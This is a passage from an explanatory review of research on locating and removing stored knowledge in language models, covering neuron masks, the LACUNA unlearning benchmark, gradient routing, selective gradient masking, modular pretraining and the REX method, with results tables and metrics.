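| One at a time | 46.1 | 4.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The masks find neurons that matter for the target, but many of those neurons also serve other passages, particularly related ones. Removing the neurons for one address damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the masks are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. The planted sentences can't settle this because each model received only one, so overlap between planted sentences couldn't be tested.

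Switching off neurons one at a time measures each neuron's effect most directly, but the masks were better at choosing a group to remove. Chang and colleagues think this is because fitting a mask accounts for many neurons together. The result gives some support for fitting masks instead of relying on single knockouts. However, these masks cover only MLP neurons, and reciting a passage word for word is a different task from answering a question about a fact.

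### Invented people in random weights

*LACUNA* (July 2026) describes a larger version of the planting experiment. The researchers continued training OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with 3.4 billion tokens about 1,200 invented people, including articles, forum posts, and questions and answers. The tests cover each person's email address, birth city, phone number and driver's licence number.

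The researchers split the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which exclude the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change every weight. Three groups contain the records to forget and three contain the records to keep, so the records to forget are stored in a known 15% of the eligible weights. The researchers tested only details that the trained model could recite.

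Unlike the planted sentences, these records are stored in a model alongside many similar ones, and the model keeps learning from ordinary text while it memorises them. The masked training also did little harm to the model's general ability.

To measure precision, the researchers give each weight a score based on how an unlearning method changed it. They then calculate

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}})$$

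where $s_{\text{in}}$ is the score of a random weight from the 15% that holds the records and $s_{\text{out}}$ is the score of a random weight from outside it, with ties counting as half. Suppose two weights inside changed by 5 and 2, and three outside changed by 4, 1 and 1. Of the six possible pairs, the inside weight changed more in five, so the AUC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 means that the method changed weights without regard to where the records are.

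Reasonable ways to score a change include its size, whether it reversed the change made during planting, and how it compares with the change in a control model. *LACUNA* reports whichever score gives a method the highest AUC, so the measure is generous to the methods.

The researchers tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit changes MLP matrices in a few early layers, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change, and SimNPO trains the model against the unwanted answers without first choosing a location. They compared these with OracleGrad, a simple method that makes the unwanted answers less likely and the wanted ones more likely, but may change only the 15% of weights known to hold the records. These are the results for email addresses:

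| Method | AUC, 1B | AUC, 7B | Forgotten text still reproduced, 1B | Forgotten text still reproduced, 7B | Change in MMLU, 1B | Change in MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 0.512 | 17.7% | 9.8% | −1.8 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 0.911 | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

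None of the existing methods had an AUC above 0.516 for any of the four kinds of detail. OracleGrad's high AUC is expected, since it was only allowed to change the place where the knowledge was stored. Its effect on the model's knowledge is more informative. OracleGrad made the model forget the addresses at least as well as the other methods did, preserved the records it was supposed to keep, and did little damage to general knowledge. SimNPO came closest to OracleGrad in the 1B model, but in the 7B model it lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail.

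The scores near 0.5 are weaker evidence of failure than they seem, because the planted weights are scattered at random and every attention head and MLP contains roughly the same share of them. A method that chooses whole matrices or layers therefore cannot raise its AUC by choosing well. Only differences between single weights within a matrix can help. The researchers checked AlphaEdit and MemFlex within the parts those methods can edit, and precision was no better there. But the test cannot reward even an accurate mask over heads, so these scores are not evidence that such masks fail.

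### Bringing the records back

The researchers also tried to recover the forgotten details. They briefly trained each unlearned model on the details of other people, then asked it about 100 people whose details it had unlearned, up to 200 times each, and counted how many had a detail leak at least once. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share, SimNPO leaked fewer, and OracleGrad leaked the fewest.

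*LACUNA* concludes that precise unlearning is more likely to erase knowledge than hide it. The email results fit this, but others do not. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad did, despite an AUC barely above chance. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers at all in the 7B model. SimNPO and OracleGrad also tended to leak the same people's details, so some records may simply be harder to remove, whatever the method. (The recovery attempt is also fairly mild, and a more determined one might separate the methods better.)

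OracleGrad also differs from the other methods in both its training objective and its location, so comparing it with them does not isolate the effect of location. Confining OracleGrad to a *wrong* 15% of the weights would isolate it, but *LACUNA* does not report that comparison. Lee and colleagues compared right and wrong weights and found no difference, but they did not try to recover the facts. It seems likely that knowing the location helps, mainly by limiting side effects and making the facts harder to recover, but how much it helps is unclear.

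### Steering knowledge into removable parts

Knowledge is hard to locate after training, so a developer could instead choose where to store it during training. Gradient routing, a technique from 2024, does this by controlling which weights each piece of text can change. *Gradient Routing*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of confining a model's knowledge of trees to a few dimensions of an MLP layer. When the model trains on words such as "tree" or "forest", the experimenter sets the gradients for the other dimensions to zero, so training changes only the chosen ones.

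*Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025) develops a variant called selective gradient masking. In each layer the researchers reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 MLP neurons for the knowledge they want to remove. What happens to a piece of training text depends on its label:

| Training text | Reserved parts while the model reads it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | On | Reserved parts only |
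| Labelled as wanted | Off | Everything except the reserved parts |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The training described in the middle row prepares the model for this by teaching it to handle ordinary text without those weights. The original form of gradient routing blocked gradients as they passed through the network, which also disturbed learning in the parts that were supposed to change. The new variant calculates all the gradients normally, then discards the ones that shouldn't be applied.

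The third row matters most in practice. Developers can already filter dangerous text out of the training data, but any classifier misses some of it. The hope is that once the reserved parts have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject will also change mostly those parts.

### Spanish stories

The first experiment used a 64-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The researchers controlled what share of the Spanish text was left unlabelled. When they filtered out the labelled Spanish, the model still learned a good deal of Spanish from even a small unlabelled share. With selective gradient masking, the model's Spanish improved much more slowly as the unlabelled share grew.

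They expressed this as leakage:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to do equally well}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens the masked model saw}}$$

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the removal, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

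$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

By this definition, filtering always has a leakage of 1. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but even the largest is tiny. The researchers also kept the number of reserved heads and neurons per layer fixed, so the reserved share was smaller in larger models.

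Measurements of the gradients support the explanation that knowledge from unlabelled text goes into the reserved weights without being directed there. Without any masking, Spanish text produced much larger gradients on the reserved weights than English text did. The evidence from the rest of the model is weaker, since Spanish and English produced gradients of similar size there. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes to the weights matters as well as their size.

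Masking made the model somewhat worse at English. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the masked model finished with about the English ability that a filtered model had reached 80% of the way through its training.

### Biology from Wikipedia

In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier and covered whole articles, so articles filed under other subjects still contained plenty of biology. The researchers compared the method with a weak filter that removed only the biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

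To make the losses easier to interpret, they converted each one into the amount of computing an ordinary model would need to reach it. After the removal, the masked model was as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 99% less computing. For the filtered models, the equivalent reductions were 95% and 96%. On neighbouring subjects, the reduction was 38% for the masked model, 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict filter. On general subjects, the masked model's reduction was about 5%, while the filtered models gained a little because they used the saved computing to train on more general text. Removing military topics instead of biology gave the same pattern.

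The masked model needed seven times as much retraining to recover its knowledge as a model treated with ordinary unlearning. The strictly filtered model, which had never seen the biology articles, needed exactly as much as the masked model. The masked model may have resisted retraining partly because it was slightly worse overall. When the researchers instead started from filtered models with the same general loss, the masked model took about as long as the weakly filtered one. It also relearned faster than that model at first, so some of the biology was probably still easy to recover.

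According to an appendix, even before the removal, with the reserved parts still on, the masked model was as poor at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. The reserved parts, one head and 64 neurons per layer, evidently could not learn much biology by themselves. Most of the apparent removal is therefore knowledge that the model never acquired. This may be fine for safety, since filtering also works by preventing a model from acquiring knowledge, but it makes the results weaker evidence that much knowledge was stored in the reserved parts.

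Results improved when the method reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology text also change the embeddings and the MLPs' output weights. The equivalent reduction was then 30% before removal and 88% after. The model did learn a good deal of biology this time, and deleting the reserved parts removed most of it.

Such a model would be a fair test of the head masks described earlier. The Wikipedia model has 512 heads, and the researchers reserved 16 of them. If someone fitted gates to biology text before the removal, those 16 should rank near the top. They might not if the reserved MLP neurons hold most of the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* does not test the reserved heads and neurons separately. One variant left all the attention heads open to every kind of text and had a worse balance between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge, but it also opened up part of the MLPs.

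### Larger models in 2026

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues add separate modules to the network instead of reserving existing parts. The paper shares two authors with *Beyond Data Filtering*. Each module learns from one category of sensitive text, and the developer can switch it on for trusted users and off for everyone else. According to AE Studio, the company where most of the team works, one model trained this way can approximate several models that were each trained with a different category filtered out, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The largest is about 20 times the size of the Wikipedia model. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any of its production models.

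These methods require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) instead tries to move hazardous knowledge within models that already have it. The method, REX, is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. It works as follows:

1. Count how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text.
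2. Copy the experts with the largest difference, and weaken the originals.
3. Train on both kinds of text, letting hazardous text change only the copies and keeping the copies off for general text.
4. Delete the copies and use a light round of ordinary unlearning to clean up what remains.

The first step is itself a form of localisation, and subtracting the count on general text helps make it specific. Without the subtraction, choosing the experts that hazardous text uses most tends to select general-purpose experts that are active on all text, much like the universal heads that Bair and colleagues had to exclude.

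In the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, deleting the added experts lowered accuracy on WMDP biology by 48.4 points and changed accuracy on MMLU by less than 3. Further training on 250 million tokens then raised the WMDP score from 32.4% to 42.8%. After the best of nine ordinary unlearning methods, the same amount of training raised the score from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

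This large difference probably overstates how well REX would resist an attacker. The developer puts the removable experts back for the further training and deletes them again afterwards, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge during that training. Someone who downloads the public model would have to train it without them. REX also keeps the attention heads frozen while it moves the knowledge, so it can't relocate anything they store. The need for a clean-up step confirms that some of the knowledge stayed outside the added experts.

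### Confined storage and ordinary storage

All these experiments show that training can store knowledge in a place the experimenter chooses, but they give little reason to think that ordinary training would confine it to a similarly small place. In preliminary tests for *LACUNA*, the researchers assigned each group of people a random set of whole attention heads and MLP neurons instead of scattered weights, and the models memorised the records about equally well. If randomly chosen heads work, then finding knowledge in a particular head after such training reflects the experimenter's choice rather than any special property of the head.

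The limited evidence on how models ordinarily store knowledge suggests that it is spread more widely. Chang and colleagues found that switching off neurons across 47 layers of GPT-2 XL erased a memorised passage much more effectively than switching off the same number in a single layer. The first layer was an exception, but switching off its neurons also damaged other passages. The *LACUNA* models memorised fewer records when confined to their masks than when free to use every weight. With masks of 1% or 2% instead of 5%, neither model memorised enough to be usable.

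This last result concerns the capacity to store details of some 200 people per group. A single fact may need less than 5% of a model, since Chang and colleagues trained whole sentences into 0.1% of the value vectors. Training might also find a better small location than a random draw does. Still, if ordinary training packed such records into a few heads, confining them should probably have worked better than it did. *LACUNA* warns that memories in ordinary models may not be very localised, and suggests that developers who must train on sensitive data confine it to known parts of the model from the start.
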